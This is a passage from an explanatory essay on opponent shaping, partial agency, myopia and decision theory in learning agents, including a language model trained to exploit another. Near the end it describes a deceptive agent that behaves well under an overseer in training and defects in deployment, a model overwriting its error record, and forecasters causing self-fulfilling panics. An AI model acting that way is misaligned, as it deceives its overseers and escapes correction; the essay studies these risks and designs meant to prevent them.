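| Good Shepherd | It takes many learning steps, all of which depend on the agent's policy |
| M-FOS | It changes in whatever way the agent has learned from experience |

In the market example, a single learning step with η = ½ takes firm 2 exactly to its best response, so the LOLA learner ends up at the leader's output. In general, one step covers only part of the distance, and the Good Shepherd's many simulated steps come closer. LookAhead, which Levi and colleagues also count as an approximation to a leader, approximates only the leader's prediction. It omits the indirect effect that distinguishes a leader from a Nash player, so it settles at the Cournot equilibrium.

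Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), a method from 2022, doesn't need a model of the other agent's learning rule. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes how it treats training as a larger game. The state of this game is the set of all players' policies, and a move is the agent's choice of policy for the next episode. The other players learn between episodes. An M-FOS agent maximizes its total payoff over many episodes, so it can accept early losses to influence what the others learn later.

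Levi and colleagues regard M-FOS as an approximate leader only to the extent that its opponent plays approximate best responses. They cite the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, where M-FOS learned to extort such an opponent. William Press and Freeman Dyson described this kind of extortion in 2012. An extortionate policy makes the extorter's gain over mutual defection a fixed multiple of the other player's gain. The other player still does best by cooperating, so an agent that holds the extorter's policy fixed and maximizes its own payoff will cooperate.

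Levi and colleagues got a similar result with their algorithm, SaSa, which searches for both players' best policies by sampling random variations. In 100 trials against a naive learner, SaSa averaged −0.73 per round, better than the −1 each player gets from mutual cooperation. The naive learner averaged −1.98, barely better than mutual defection.

### Leaving an equilibrium

The shaping term can make both learners worse off when both use it. Letcher and colleagues imagine two riders who face in opposite directions on a tandem and pedal with forces x and y. The riders want their forces to cancel out, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. They try to minimize the losses

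L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x

L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

Naive learners stop when x + y = 1, where their average loss is zero. Every such point is a Nash equilibrium, because neither rider can reduce their own loss while the other's force stays the same. If one rider pedals harder, the other's next learning step will be towards pedalling less, so LOLA learners each pedal harder to make the other give way. With a step size of 0.1, they settle at x + y = 4/3, with an average loss of 4/9. Riders who knew that they would choose alike would choose x + y = ½, and their average loss would be −¼.

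Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant. Their remedy, stable opponent shaping (SOS), multiplies the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1, so that p = 0 gives LookAhead and p = 1 gives LOLA with the anticipation term restored. SOS recalculates p at every step, lowering it if full shaping would oppose the LookAhead direction too strongly and shrinking it towards zero as the players' naive gradients approach zero.

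An SOS learner therefore treats the other learner's next step as dependent on its own policy while they are far from equilibrium, and increasingly holds that step fixed as they approach one. Shaping can influence which equilibrium they reach but can't push them away from it. Letcher and colleagues prove that SOS converges to stable equilibria from nearby starting points if the steps are small enough. In 300 runs of the tandem game, SOS reached an average loss of zero. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA, while LookAhead learners mostly defected.

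This stability has a drawback, which Hutter illustrates with a version of the ultimatum game. A proposer may split $10 equally or keep $8 and offer $2, and the responder always accepts an equal split. A naive responder learns to accept the $2, since the alternative is nothing. But if the responder accepts unequal splits less than five eighths of the time, the proposer gains by moving towards equal ones. A LOLA responder that assumes large enough learning steps may therefore learn to reject unequal splits more often. An SOS responder can't, because SOS always keeps to the general direction of LookAhead, which here is towards accepting.

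Hutter also let the two algorithms play the tandem game against each other. Two SOS learners do better than two LOLA learners, but LOLA exploits SOS and is the better choice against either opponent. People who each choose an algorithm for their agent therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### When the other agent is a shaper too

Two LOLA learners are also wrong about each other, since each expects the other to take naive steps. Suppose both firms use LOLA with η = ½. With the original update, which omits the anticipation term, they end up like two firms that both assume a response of −½, and each earns 11.52 instead of the Cournot profit of 16. With the anticipation term, they earn nothing, like two firms that both try to be the Stackelberg leader.

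COLA, which Willi and colleagues published in 2022, replaces the assumption of a naive opponent with a learned model of the other agent's update. The agent still treats the other's next step as dependent on its own policy, but it tries to model that dependence accurately. Bresnahan's condition for consistent conjectures similarly requires firms to be correct about how their rivals respond to them.

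POLA, also from 2022, addresses a different weakness, which is that a LOLA learner's prediction of what the other agent will do next depends on an arbitrary choice about how to store probabilities. This happens because a program can store a 90% chance of cooperating as 0.9 or as the logarithm of the odds, and a gradient step of the same size changes the agent's behaviour by different amounts in the two cases. As Aghajohari and colleagues explain, POLA removes this dependence by measuring the size of a step by how much it changes the agent's behaviour.

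Better predictions don't settle what a shaper should do when both players want to lead. In Levi and colleagues' version of Chicken, both drivers get 0 if they both swerve and −100 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. A leader goes straight, so the drivers crash if both try to lead.

Hutter reports that learners using LOLA or SOS cooperated robustly, even in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, when they could also predict each other's moves. In Chicken, shaping could still lead to the worst outcome for both learners, because they prefer different equilibria and each tries to steer the other towards its own.

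Levi and colleagues' solution is for the agent to maximize something other than its own payoff. It still assumes that the other player will best-respond to its choice, but it picks the strategy with the highest value of some measure of welfare, w:

x = argmax over x of w(x, y*(x))

Levi and colleagues call the result a welfare equilibrium when both players choose this way. A Stackelberg leader is the special case in which w is the agent's own payoff. If both drivers in Chicken instead maximize the payoff of whichever driver does worse, each swerves about 99% of the time, which is the mixed Nash equilibrium, and has an expected payoff of about −0.01.

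No single measure of welfare works in every game. In a standard example, two friends want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. At either concert, the friend who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. Maximizing the lower payoff doesn't tell them which concert to choose, so they may fail to coordinate. If both minimize the difference between their payoffs, they arrive at the mixed equilibrium and expect 2/3 each. In another game, minimizing the difference gives both players less than maximizing the lower payoff would.

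Levi and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm, WelFuSe, that tries several measures over repeated episodes and keeps those that bring the agent the most reward. In Chicken, it learned to maximize its own payoff against a naive learner, and so won. Against a copy of itself, it learned to use the other measures, and the two avoided crashing. The method works only if the agent can restart the game several times with the same opponent and the list of measures includes a suitable one.

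The tandem game shows why a selfish agent might give up leading. If the forces must lie between −2 and 3, two leaders each push with a force of 3 and each lose 30. A leader paired with a rider who minimizes the larger of the two losses loses 6.24, and that rider loses 11.24. Two riders who both minimize the larger loss lose nothing. Leading is therefore the worse choice whichever of these two strategies the other rider uses.

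Hutter found that the more aggressive algorithm was the better choice in the same game, but his LOLA learners faced opponents that yielded. An SOS learner keeps adjusting to the pressure, while the rider in Levi and colleagues' comparison chooses a force of ½ and stays there. Whether leading helps therefore depends on whether the opponent responds as the leader assumes.

A welfare equilibrium changes the agent's objective and leaves that assumption in place. Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games*, also change the objective. Each agent minimizes its own loss plus c times the other's, and adjusts c as it learns. A positive c makes the agent more cooperative, and a negative c more hostile. They designed the method partly for games such as the Stag Hunt, where they report that LOLA and SOS tend to converge to the worse of two equilibria.

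### Larger games

Second derivatives are costly to calculate for large neural networks, and simulating many learning steps takes a great deal of memory. In LOQA, Aghajohari and colleagues avoid both by modelling how the other agent chooses and ignoring how it learns. They assume that it estimates the long-run value Q of each action and takes actions of higher value more often:

P(b) = exp(Q(b)) / Σ exp(Q(b′))

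where the sum runs over all its possible actions b′. The agent's policy affects these values, because it determines what usually follows each action. A LOQA agent holds the rule that turns values into choices fixed and lets the values vary with its own policy.

In the coin game on a 3×3 grid, LOQA agents averaged a reward of 0.3 per step with each other, close to the 0.35 of agents that always cooperate. Against an agent that always defects, they averaged −0.05. LOQA took 2 hours to train, while POLA took 8 hours to achieve similar results.

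On larger grids an agent needs more moves to reach a coin, so it is less likely to discover retaliation by chance. Aghajohari and colleagues set a demanding test in which agents had to cooperate with each other and also resist a constant defector. Every LOQA run passed on grids up to 6×6, and one run failed on the 7×7 grid. No POLA or M-FOS run passed on any grid larger than 3×3. LOQA can't be expected to shape an agent that doesn't choose by estimated values, and it currently works only with a finite list of actions.

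### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether one language model can shape another through play alone. They trained two copies of Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, with reinforcement learning. The models played repeated games with two actions each, and in every round each model had to reply with one token that stood for its action.

The naive model received the rules and the previous round's moves, and it updated its parameters after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper also received a running count of outcomes across five successive episodes, and it updated only after the fifth, to increase its total payoff over all five. It could therefore learn which ways of playing led the naive model to change in the shaper's favour, without access to that model's parameters.

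In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0. The table shows average payoffs per round after training, over five or ten runs.

| Game | Two naive models | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
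| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In Chicken, two naive models always ended with one swerving and the other going straight, but which one swerved varied between runs. A shaper always got its preferred outcome. In the Stag Hunt, nine out of ten naive pairs ended up hunting hares, while every pair with a shaper hunted stags. The last row comes from a variant in which mutual cooperation gave the shaper a payoff of 6 and left its opponent's payoffs unchanged. There, the shaper led its opponent to cooperate and cooperated in return.

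In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper exploited the other model in stages. It first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the other model cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to almost nothing. The shaper had to encourage initially less cooperative opponents for longer, but its average payoff was still between 3.95 and 3.99 against models whose initial probability of cooperating was about 75%, 50% or 25%.

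Garcia Segura and colleagues checked whether the shaper's extra information could explain its success. They gave one of two naive models a count of the outcomes in the current episode. This made no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma or matching pennies. In Chicken, the better-informed model won 80% of the runs. But when the researchers relabelled the other model's actions, which also changed its initial tendencies, the better-informed model always lost. A shaper won against the same opponent.

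The payoff of 3.96 is higher than any extortionate policy could obtain from an opponent that best-responds. The naive model could have guaranteed itself at least 1 per round by always defecting, but it got 0.10, so its policy fails the Nash deviation test by a wide margin. Similarly, the naive model could have averaged 0 in matching pennies by choosing at random. The shaper evidently did more than lead a self-interested opponent, and brought the naive model to a point where it stopped improving or improved too slowly to matter.

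It is uncertain how easily this would happen with other learners. Garcia Segura and colleagues adjusted the shaper's training settings for each game, and sometimes for each opponent, but kept mostly standard settings for the naive models. The shaper also faced a naive learner in each of these games, so the results don't show whether two shaping language models would crash in Chicken as two LOLA learners can. The models could influence each other only through their moves, and models that could negotiate or threaten each other in ordinary language might behave differently.

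## Which rule learning and evolution converge to

Researchers had to design opponent shaping deliberately, because ordinary learners ignore their influence on what other agents learn. In *Partial Agency*, Demski argues that selection processes, including machine learning, markets and biological evolution, by default produce partial agents, which similarly ignore some of their influence. He knew of no learning setup that reliably produces full agents.

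This is puzzling at first, because selection should favour an agent that can do better by using a channel its competitors ignore, however its designers arranged the incentives. Demski's answer depends on how a learning process assigns credit for good results.

### Credit for influence

His main example is a neural network that answers a series of questions and learns from each one. Suppose it could make the next question much easier by answering the current one slightly worse. After the current question, training weakens the parts of the network that made the answer worse. After the next, it strengthens whichever parts gave the easy answer, whether or not they helped make the question easy. The parts that made the first answer worse take all of the weakening but share the strengthening with the rest of the network, so they tend to disappear.

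Reinforcement learning trains an agent with rewards and credits its actions for rewards that come later. But learning requires repetition, so Demski expects even these agents to ignore effects that reach beyond one training episode or lie far in the future.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, suggested a more general explanation in a comment. He imagines a learning process outside the universe that simulates all of history, scores the result, improves the agent and starts again. The resulting agent would use every way it could influence the result, and in games it would exploit other players' beliefs about it instead of playing a Nash equilibrium. A real learning process works inside the world with smaller pieces of data, which it treats as independent samples from one source. If each piece is a question and its answer, the process can't represent an answer's effect on the next question.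 If each piece records one game, it can't represent an opponent who changes policy between games.

Demski first accepted this explanation but later decided that independence was "a red herring". His counterexample is Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that uses every computable hypothesis and initially gives simpler ones more weight. It doesn't assume that observations are independent. Its forecast is a weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions, so a hypothesis with enough weight could influence the world through the forecast. After each observation, the method multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales all the weights. This calculation doesn't include how much the hypothesis influenced the forecast.

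Suppose a manipulative hypothesis has 99% of the weight and a freeloading one has 1%. In every odd round, the manipulator distorts the forecast to make the next round easy to predict. It assigns the actual outcome of the odd round a probability of 50%, while the freeloader assigns it 80%. In the easy rounds, both assign 99%. Each pair of rounds therefore multiplies the manipulator's weight relative to the freeloader's by 0.625, and after ten pairs the freeloader has slightly more weight. Eventually the manipulator has too little weight to move the forecast.

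Shah replied that he had offered independence only as an especially clean case. He also doubted that partial agency would last in powerful systems, because a model that can reason and has the goal of maximizing something over all of history could work out which channels it was neglecting.

Wei Dai raised the related problem that training might produce a model whose goal is a low number in the computer memory that records its errors. Such a model would give good answers until it found a way to overwrite the record. Demski agreed that short-sighted training isn't enough to rule this out. His claim is about which behaviour training favours while the rules of the process remain intact, so it doesn't settle what goals a trained model will have.

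### Action values in Newcomb's problem

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves more precise results about one class of learners. In a Markov decision process, the usual model of reinforcement learning, the agent's next state and reward depend on its current state and action. In a Newcomblike decision process, which the paper defines, they also depend directly on the agent's policy.

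They give the example of a self-driving car. Its makers might run a trial in which they choose careful or aggressive driving at random each day, without other drivers knowing which. The trial may show that careful driving is better. But once people know that such cars are always careful, they may cut in front of them more often. The trial measures only the effect of driving carefully on a given day, not the effect of being known as a careful driver.

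The learners in question are value-based. They keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the reward to expect after each action in each state, and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the visible box is worth 5 and the opaque box, if full, is worth 10. The predictor reads the agent's policy and fills the opaque box with probability p, which is the agent's own probability of one-boxing. The true action values are therefore

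q(one box) = 10p

q(both boxes) = 10p + 5

Two-boxing is always worth 5 more than one-boxing. But averaging the two values with weights p and 1 − p gives the whole policy a value of 5 + 5p, which is highest when the agent always one-boxes (p = 1).

| Probability of one-boxing | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
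| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A learner that starts by one-boxing 90% of the time finds that two-boxing has a higher payoff, so it two-boxes more often. The payoffs of both choices then fall, but two-boxing still has the higher one, and the learner continues until it always two-boxes and gets 5.

Bell and colleagues prove that this happens generally. Suppose that the learner comes to choose almost only the actions with the highest estimates, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. Then it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one where every action it uses is among the best given that policy. If any action were better than one it uses, its estimates would eventually reflect the difference and it would move away from the policy. In terms of f(y, x), it can settle only at a fixed point. In a symmetric game against an opponent who uses the same policy, the ratifiable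 policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium with themselves, so in the twins' Prisoner's Dilemma the learner can settle only on defection.

The learner's estimates become accurate only if it keeps trying every action. If it stops exploring, it may never discover that an unused action is better. The theorem then guarantees only that the actions it still uses are equally good, and any policy that always picks the same action meets that condition. A learner that has stopped trying two-boxing can therefore remain a one-boxer.

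A Q-value is an average of the rewards that follow an action, so it is closer to an evidential agent's expectation than to an intervention. These learners two-box because the predictor reads the policy. Once the policy is fixed, the action drawn from it provides no further evidence about the prediction, much as in the tickle defence. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of the problem, the predictor instead predicts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomize unpredictably. That version fits an ordinary Markov decision process. If the predictor is accurate enough, a learner would learn to one-box because one-boxing pays more on average.

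### Learners that never settle

If small changes in the policy cause only small changes in the environment, a ratifiable policy always exists. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, as does Halpern's for ratifiable acts. But a learner may be unable to reach such a policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, survival is worth 10, the journey is free and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, for an average of 5. An epsilon-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated value, except when it occasionally explores at random. It can never mix evenly between two actions, so it never converges.

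Such a learner may still spend half its days in each city over the long run. This doesn't help, because Death reads the learner's current policy, which is nearly deterministic on any given day. As the learner explores less, its average reward approaches zero.

A softmax learner can mix its actions, because it chooses each one with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's estimated value and β is called the temperature. As the temperature falls over time, the learner favours higher estimates more strongly. Bell and colleagues tested this learner on a variant of Death in Damascus in which someone who meets Death in Aleppo still gets 5. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. The learner reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

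Slow cooling doesn't always make a learner converge. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with equal probability. A softmax learner near that policy tends to move away from it, and they prove that the learner almost surely never converges. They suspect that the same happens in rock-paper-scissors when the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning and the opponent plays with the same probabilities as the learner. A learner that has mostly played rock finds paper more rewarding, so it shifts to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. In simulations, epsilon-greedy learners repeated this cycle more and more slowly.

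### Scoring whole policies

The outcome changes if a learner assigns values to policies. Suppose it commits to one-boxing for a long time, records the average reward, and then does the same with two-boxing. In the example above, it would record 10 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing, and would keep one-boxing. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work by Albert and Heiner and by Oesterheld on learners of this kind, which converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. In principle, a learner could also predict the average reward of policies it hasn't tried, but it is not yet known whether this is practical.

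Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's probabilities directly, might seem to belong in this group. Bell and colleagues leave them for future work, but the Newcomb example shows why the details matter. Its payoff is

f(y, x) = 5 + 10x − 5y

The standard method makes higher-reward actions more likely, and its formula treats the reward for each action as independent of the policy. It therefore follows the slope in y alone, which is −5, and learns to two-box. A method that changes the whole policy slightly, waits for the predictor to respond and compares the average rewards follows the slope of f(x, x), which is +5, and learns to one-box.

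The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* also evaluates whole policies. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of choice for agents whose models of the world may all be wrong. If such an agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to several models, it judges each policy by its expected reward under the worst of them. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent still counts the value its policy would have had in them, much as an updateless agent does. This keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan.

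The agent faced Newcomb's problem with $1 in the visible box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. From a range of probabilities of one-boxing, it chose the probability with the highest value. If the predictor's accuracy is α, each extra unit of that probability changes the expected payoff by 10(2α − 1) − 1, which is positive when α is above 0.55. In simulations, the agent one-boxed above this threshold and two-boxed below it.

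The agent learned nothing in this test, because the researchers gave it both the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Any planner that maximized f(x, x) with the same information would have chosen the same policy. The agent did learn in a separate experiment without a predictor, where it chose repeatedly between two gambles. In risky worlds, the gamble that usually gave more points could also lose 1,000. When nearly all worlds were risky, the agent suffered this loss in 4% of runs, compared with 65% for an ordinary Bayesian agent that wrongly expected safety. A Bayesian agent with accurate expectations did equally well. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent lost a median of 39.6 points through caution, compared with a median loss of 0.4 for the Bayesian agent. These results support worst-case reasoning under some conditions, but don't show that the agent can learn how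 a predictor responds to its policy.

### Correlated evolution

Natural selection also acts on whole strategies when organisms inherit them. In the simplest models, individuals meet at random, so every strategy faces the same mixture of partners. In *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), Skyrms considered populations in which individuals meet their own kind more often than chance would predict, perhaps because relatives live close together. The average fitness of a strategy A is then

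U(A) = Σ P(B | A) · u(A, B)

where P(B | A) is the probability that an individual with strategy A meets one with strategy B, and u(A, B) is its payoff. This is Jeffrey's formula for evidential expected utility. Selection increases the share of strategies whose fitness is above average, so a strategy can spread because of the partners it tends to meet, even if it has no effect on what those partners do.

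The twins' payoffs show how much correlation cooperation needs. Suppose each individual meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population, of whom a share x cooperate. The two strategies then have fitness

U(cooperate) = 3r + 3(1 − r)x

U(defect) = 1 + 4(1 − r)x

If r is 0.6, cooperation is fitter for every x and takes over. If r is below one third, defection takes over. In both cases, every individual would get a higher payoff by defecting against its actual partner. Selection can still favour cooperation, because defectors are more likely than cooperators to meet other defectors.

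At intermediate values of r, selection reflects the correlation between partners' strategies but not how a strategy changes the population as it spreads. If r is 0.4, the population settles where one third of its members cooperate. Cooperators and defectors then both average a payoff of 1.8, although everyone would get 3 if all cooperated. A defector in a fully cooperative population earns more than its neighbours, and this advantage doesn't depend on what will happen once defectors are common. Demski calls evolution partial because it favours genes that improve their carriers' relative success in the current population, even though spreading those genes changes the population.

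### Agents that predict themselves

In Skyrms's model, the correlation comes from the way individuals meet, and they needn't know about it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn about such correlations and use them to choose. An ordinary Bayesian agent keeps its beliefs about its environment separate from its beliefs about its own policy. The paper's embedded agent instead assigns probabilities to complete "universes", each of which specifies the agent's behaviour and everyone else's. It updates these probabilities when it acts as well as when it observes.

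In a repeated game, the players in each possible universe choose independently, given the moves so far, but the agent doesn't know which universe it is in. If it gives extra weight to universes whose players are alike, its own cooperation is evidence that the other player is cooperating too. The agent conditions on its action when it chooses, so it follows evidential decision theory.

Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with two such agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each agent gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each agent cares only about the current round. It initially assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy of it, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same distribution as its own. Let c be its current probability that the other is a copy.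 Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 point whatever the other does, but raises the other's probability of cooperating by c, which adds 2c to the agent's expected payoff. The agent therefore cooperates when c is above one half.

The agents are in fact identical, so they always make the same move. If they start by defecting, each round of matching moves is further evidence that they are copies. Let mₖ be the initial probability that a randomly drawn policy would defect for k rounds against a defector. After k rounds of mutual defection,

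c = α / (α + (1 − α)mₖ)

If α is 10%, c passes one half once mₖ falls below one ninth, and both agents cooperate from then on. But mₖ can't fall below the initial probability of policies that would go on defecting forever. If that probability is 5%, c never passes one half for agents whose α is below about 4.8%, so they defect in every round.

Meulemans and colleagues call both outcomes subjective embedded equilibria. In an exact equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including what it infers about the others from its own action, and the actual course of play never contradicts those beliefs. They prove that embedded agents in a repeated game come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if each agent initially gives some probability to the universe it is in and never gives zero probability to any possible sequence of moves.

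If the agents don't treat their own actions as evidence about the others' actions, the equilibrium reduces to a subjective Nash equilibrium. Each agent then best-responds to fixed beliefs about the other players, and play never contradicts those beliefs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that, in repeated games where everyone sees all the moves, a subjective Nash equilibrium produces the same play as some ordinary Nash equilibrium.

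The theorem guarantees that the agents' predictions become accurate about what actually happens. Two agents that always cooperate never test the belief that if one defected, the other would too, so they may keep believing it. Their initial beliefs can therefore determine whether they cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high α on grounds of simplicity, because describing two identical agents takes about half as much information as describing two different ones.

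They also chose the evidential rule in advance, partly because it permits cooperation and partly because current predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions. Experience changes the agents' beliefs but not this rule. An agent that started with the same beliefs but, like a causal decision theorist, updated only on its observations would defect in every round.

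### Language models' answers to Newcomblike questions

Language models first learn to predict human writing, which includes arguments for both one-boxing and two-boxing, so their stated views needn't match what reward-based training would produce. In *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024), Oesterheld and colleagues tested models from several companies, using questions with uncontroversial answers to measure skill and questions on which decision theorists disagree to measure attitudes. Attitudes varied considerably between models, and more skilled models tended to favour evidential decision theory. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

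*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses questions of this kind to measure how similar two models are. One question is whether to cooperate with an exact copy whose choice the agent can't observe. Another is whether waking late causes heart attacks when a gene causes both. Similarity is the proportion of questions that both models answer the same way, which would be about 34.1% if they answered at random. A high score can mean that both models favour evidential reasoning, that both favour causal reasoning, or that they make the same mistakes.

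A model's answer about playing against a copy of itself is also weak evidence of what it would learn to do in that position. Garcia Segura and colleagues' two naive models started as copies, yet both learned to defect. Each updated separately on its own rewards, so its training did not account for any similarity between its choices and the other's.

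## Rules written to make an agent ignore chosen effects

Training can unintentionally make a system ignore some of its influence. AI safety researchers have also designed rules that make an agent ignore particular effects on purpose, such as its influence on its overseers or on a user's preferences. Under these rules, the agent holds fixed the facts its designer chose, even if it could easily change them, whereas a causal decision theorist holds a fact fixed because her act can't change it.

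### Weights that differ between decisions

Demski's formal definition of short-sightedness, which he calls myopia, applies to an agent that makes a series of decisions and receives a series of rewards. A generalized objective gives a weight fₙ(i) to every reward i at every decision n. At decision n, the agent tries to maximize

Σ fₙ(i) · rᵢ

where rᵢ is the ith reward and the sum runs over all the rewards. In the extreme case of absolute myopia, fₙ(i) is 1 if i = n and 0 otherwise, so the agent considers only the next reward.

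The objective is myopic if one can't write the weights as f(i), without reference to n. An agent that discounts later rewards by a constant factor c is not myopic, because it can use the weights f(i) = cⁱ at every decision. An agent that counts the next reward in full and every later reward at half its value is myopic. At decision 1, it would rather get 5 points as its third reward than 3 points as its second, since these are worth 2.5 and 1.5 to it. At decision 2, the 3 points are the next reward and count in full, while the 5 points are still worth 2.5, so it takes the 3 points.

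The weights alone don't determine what the agent does, because its best choice at one decision can depend on its choices at others. Demski therefore thinks the definition needs an equilibrium concept such as Nash equilibrium, with each decision treated as a player, though he doesn't regard the decisions as separate agents.

He also describes myopia as a refusal to take certain Pareto improvements, which are changes that make something better and nothing worse. Suppose an agent makes two decisions and then receives a reward for each. At each decision, it can give up 1 point of that decision's reward to add 3 points to the other. An absolutely myopic agent declines both times and gets 0 for each decision, although it could have had 2 for each. The two decisions form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Demski notes that the agent must not coordinate them through bargaining or the kind of cooperation possible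 between twins, because that would move it towards full agency.

An agent that took every Pareto improvement would, he argues, behave as if it had a single set of weights f(i). The Pareto account covers more cases than the generalized objective. For example, an agent with constant discounting might face Newcomb's problem repeatedly, at long intervals. It would take both boxes each time, because any benefit to its reputation would come too late to matter much, but it would gladly bind itself to one-boxing in future rounds. Its weights are consistent, yet it passes up a Pareto improvement. However, the Pareto account identifies myopic agents only by what they fail to do, while the weights specify what an agent is trying to achieve.

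### A forecast that changes the event

A forecaster can be absolutely myopic and still manipulate the world. Suppose it announces a probability p for some event, and the announcement makes the event's true probability

q = 0.2 + 0.5p

The penalty is the squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. A forecaster that holds q fixed does best to report p = q. Its report therefore solves p = 0.2 + 0.5p, which gives p = 0.4. The event then happens 40% of the time, and the expected penalty is 0.24.

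A forecaster that takes its influence on q into account minimizes

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = 0.2 + 0.1p

The expected penalty is lowest when p is 0, so the forecaster reports that the event won't happen. The event still happens 20% of the time, so the forecast is inaccurate, but the expected penalty is only 0.20 because rarer events are easier to predict.

Both forecasters count only the reward for the current forecast, and the manipulation works through that reward, so setting the weights on later rewards to zero can't prevent it. Demski acknowledges this gap and mentions forecasters that choose strategically between self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the forecaster announces 10%, but a 99% chance if the forecaster announces 99% and causes a panic. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected penalty is 0.09 for the first and 0.0099 for the second,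 so a forecaster that minimizes its expected penalty causes the panic.

Holding the probability fixed only partly solves the problem. Each of the two forecasts is the best one given the probability that results from it, so both are fixed points. A forecaster that ignores its influence has no reason to seek out the panic, but it could still end up at that fixed point.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, wanted a stricter form of myopia, in which an agent's objective depends only on its output, not on the output's consequences. He accepted that self-fulfilling predictions would remain possible, but he was less concerned about them if the agent wasn't selecting them for deceptive ends. Demski replied that this restriction is hard to state, because one can turn any goal about the world into a goal about outputs by scoring each output by the expected value of its consequences.

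### Assuming no influence on other agents

Shimi and Hubinger (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, looked for a rule that would exclude deception without having to define it. An agent deceives people to change what they do, so an agent following LCDT ("lonely causal decision theory") assumes that it can't influence anyone else's decisions.

The rule requires a causal graph in which the nodes that represent agents' decisions carry a label. When the agent chooses, it traces every path from its own decision to another labelled decision and cuts the last arrow. It does this for its own future decisions too. Each decision that loses an arrow needs a new probability distribution, which the agent calculates from a fixed prior over its own acts. If its act a affects another agent's decision H directly, and π(a) is the prior probability of a, the new distribution is

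P′(H) = Σ π(a) · P(H | do(a))

This is the same for every act the agent considers. The agent then chooses as a causal decision theorist would, but using the altered graph.

Suppose a robot wants a door open, and a person nearby will open it with probability 90% if the robot asks and 10% if it doesn't. If the robot's prior probability of asking is one half, it expects the person to open the door with probability 50% whether or not it asks, so it won't ask if asking takes any effort. Shimi and Hubinger concede that their agent couldn't get a human to open a door for it.

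LCDT holds more fixed than Nash equilibrium does. In the market with two firms, a Nash player that moves first holds only the follower's plan fixed and makes 6 units. An LCDT firm would hold the follower's output fixed. If its prior is that it will make 4 units, it expects the follower to make 4, so it makes 4. If its prior is that it will make 6, it expects the follower to make 3, so it makes 4.5. The prior had no effect in Shimi and Hubinger's test problems, but they note that it can matter when the agent and someone who responds to it both influence the same outcome, as both firms influence the price here.

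One of their tests represents a deceptive AI system. The agent makes a series of choices without knowing whether it is in training, where an overseer checks its actions, or in deployment, where nobody does. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the series, while defecting in deployment earns 4. Cooperating takes the agent to the next choice, and cooperating at the last one earns nothing. With one choice of each kind, an agent that defects with probability d expects

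d + 4d(1 − d)

This is highest when d is 5/8. An agent that chose its policy this way would therefore sometimes behave well in training in order to defect later.

An LCDT agent assumes it can't influence the overseer, so it is indifferent between its options in training. In deployment it prefers to defect. Since it can't tell whether it is in training or deployment, it always defects. Shimi and Hubinger consider this the right result, because developers can then observe the defection in training and correct it.

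The main proposed use for LCDT agents is as simulators. One example is an agent that imitates HCH, an idealized process in which simulated humans answer questions by consulting further simulated humans. The agent earns utility when its output matches what HCH would say. Its output affects the match without going through another agent's decision, so it still has a reason to imitate well. A causal agent might also alter its model of HCH to make the answers easier to predict. An LCDT agent sees no benefit in this because it assumes it can't influence the simulated humans.

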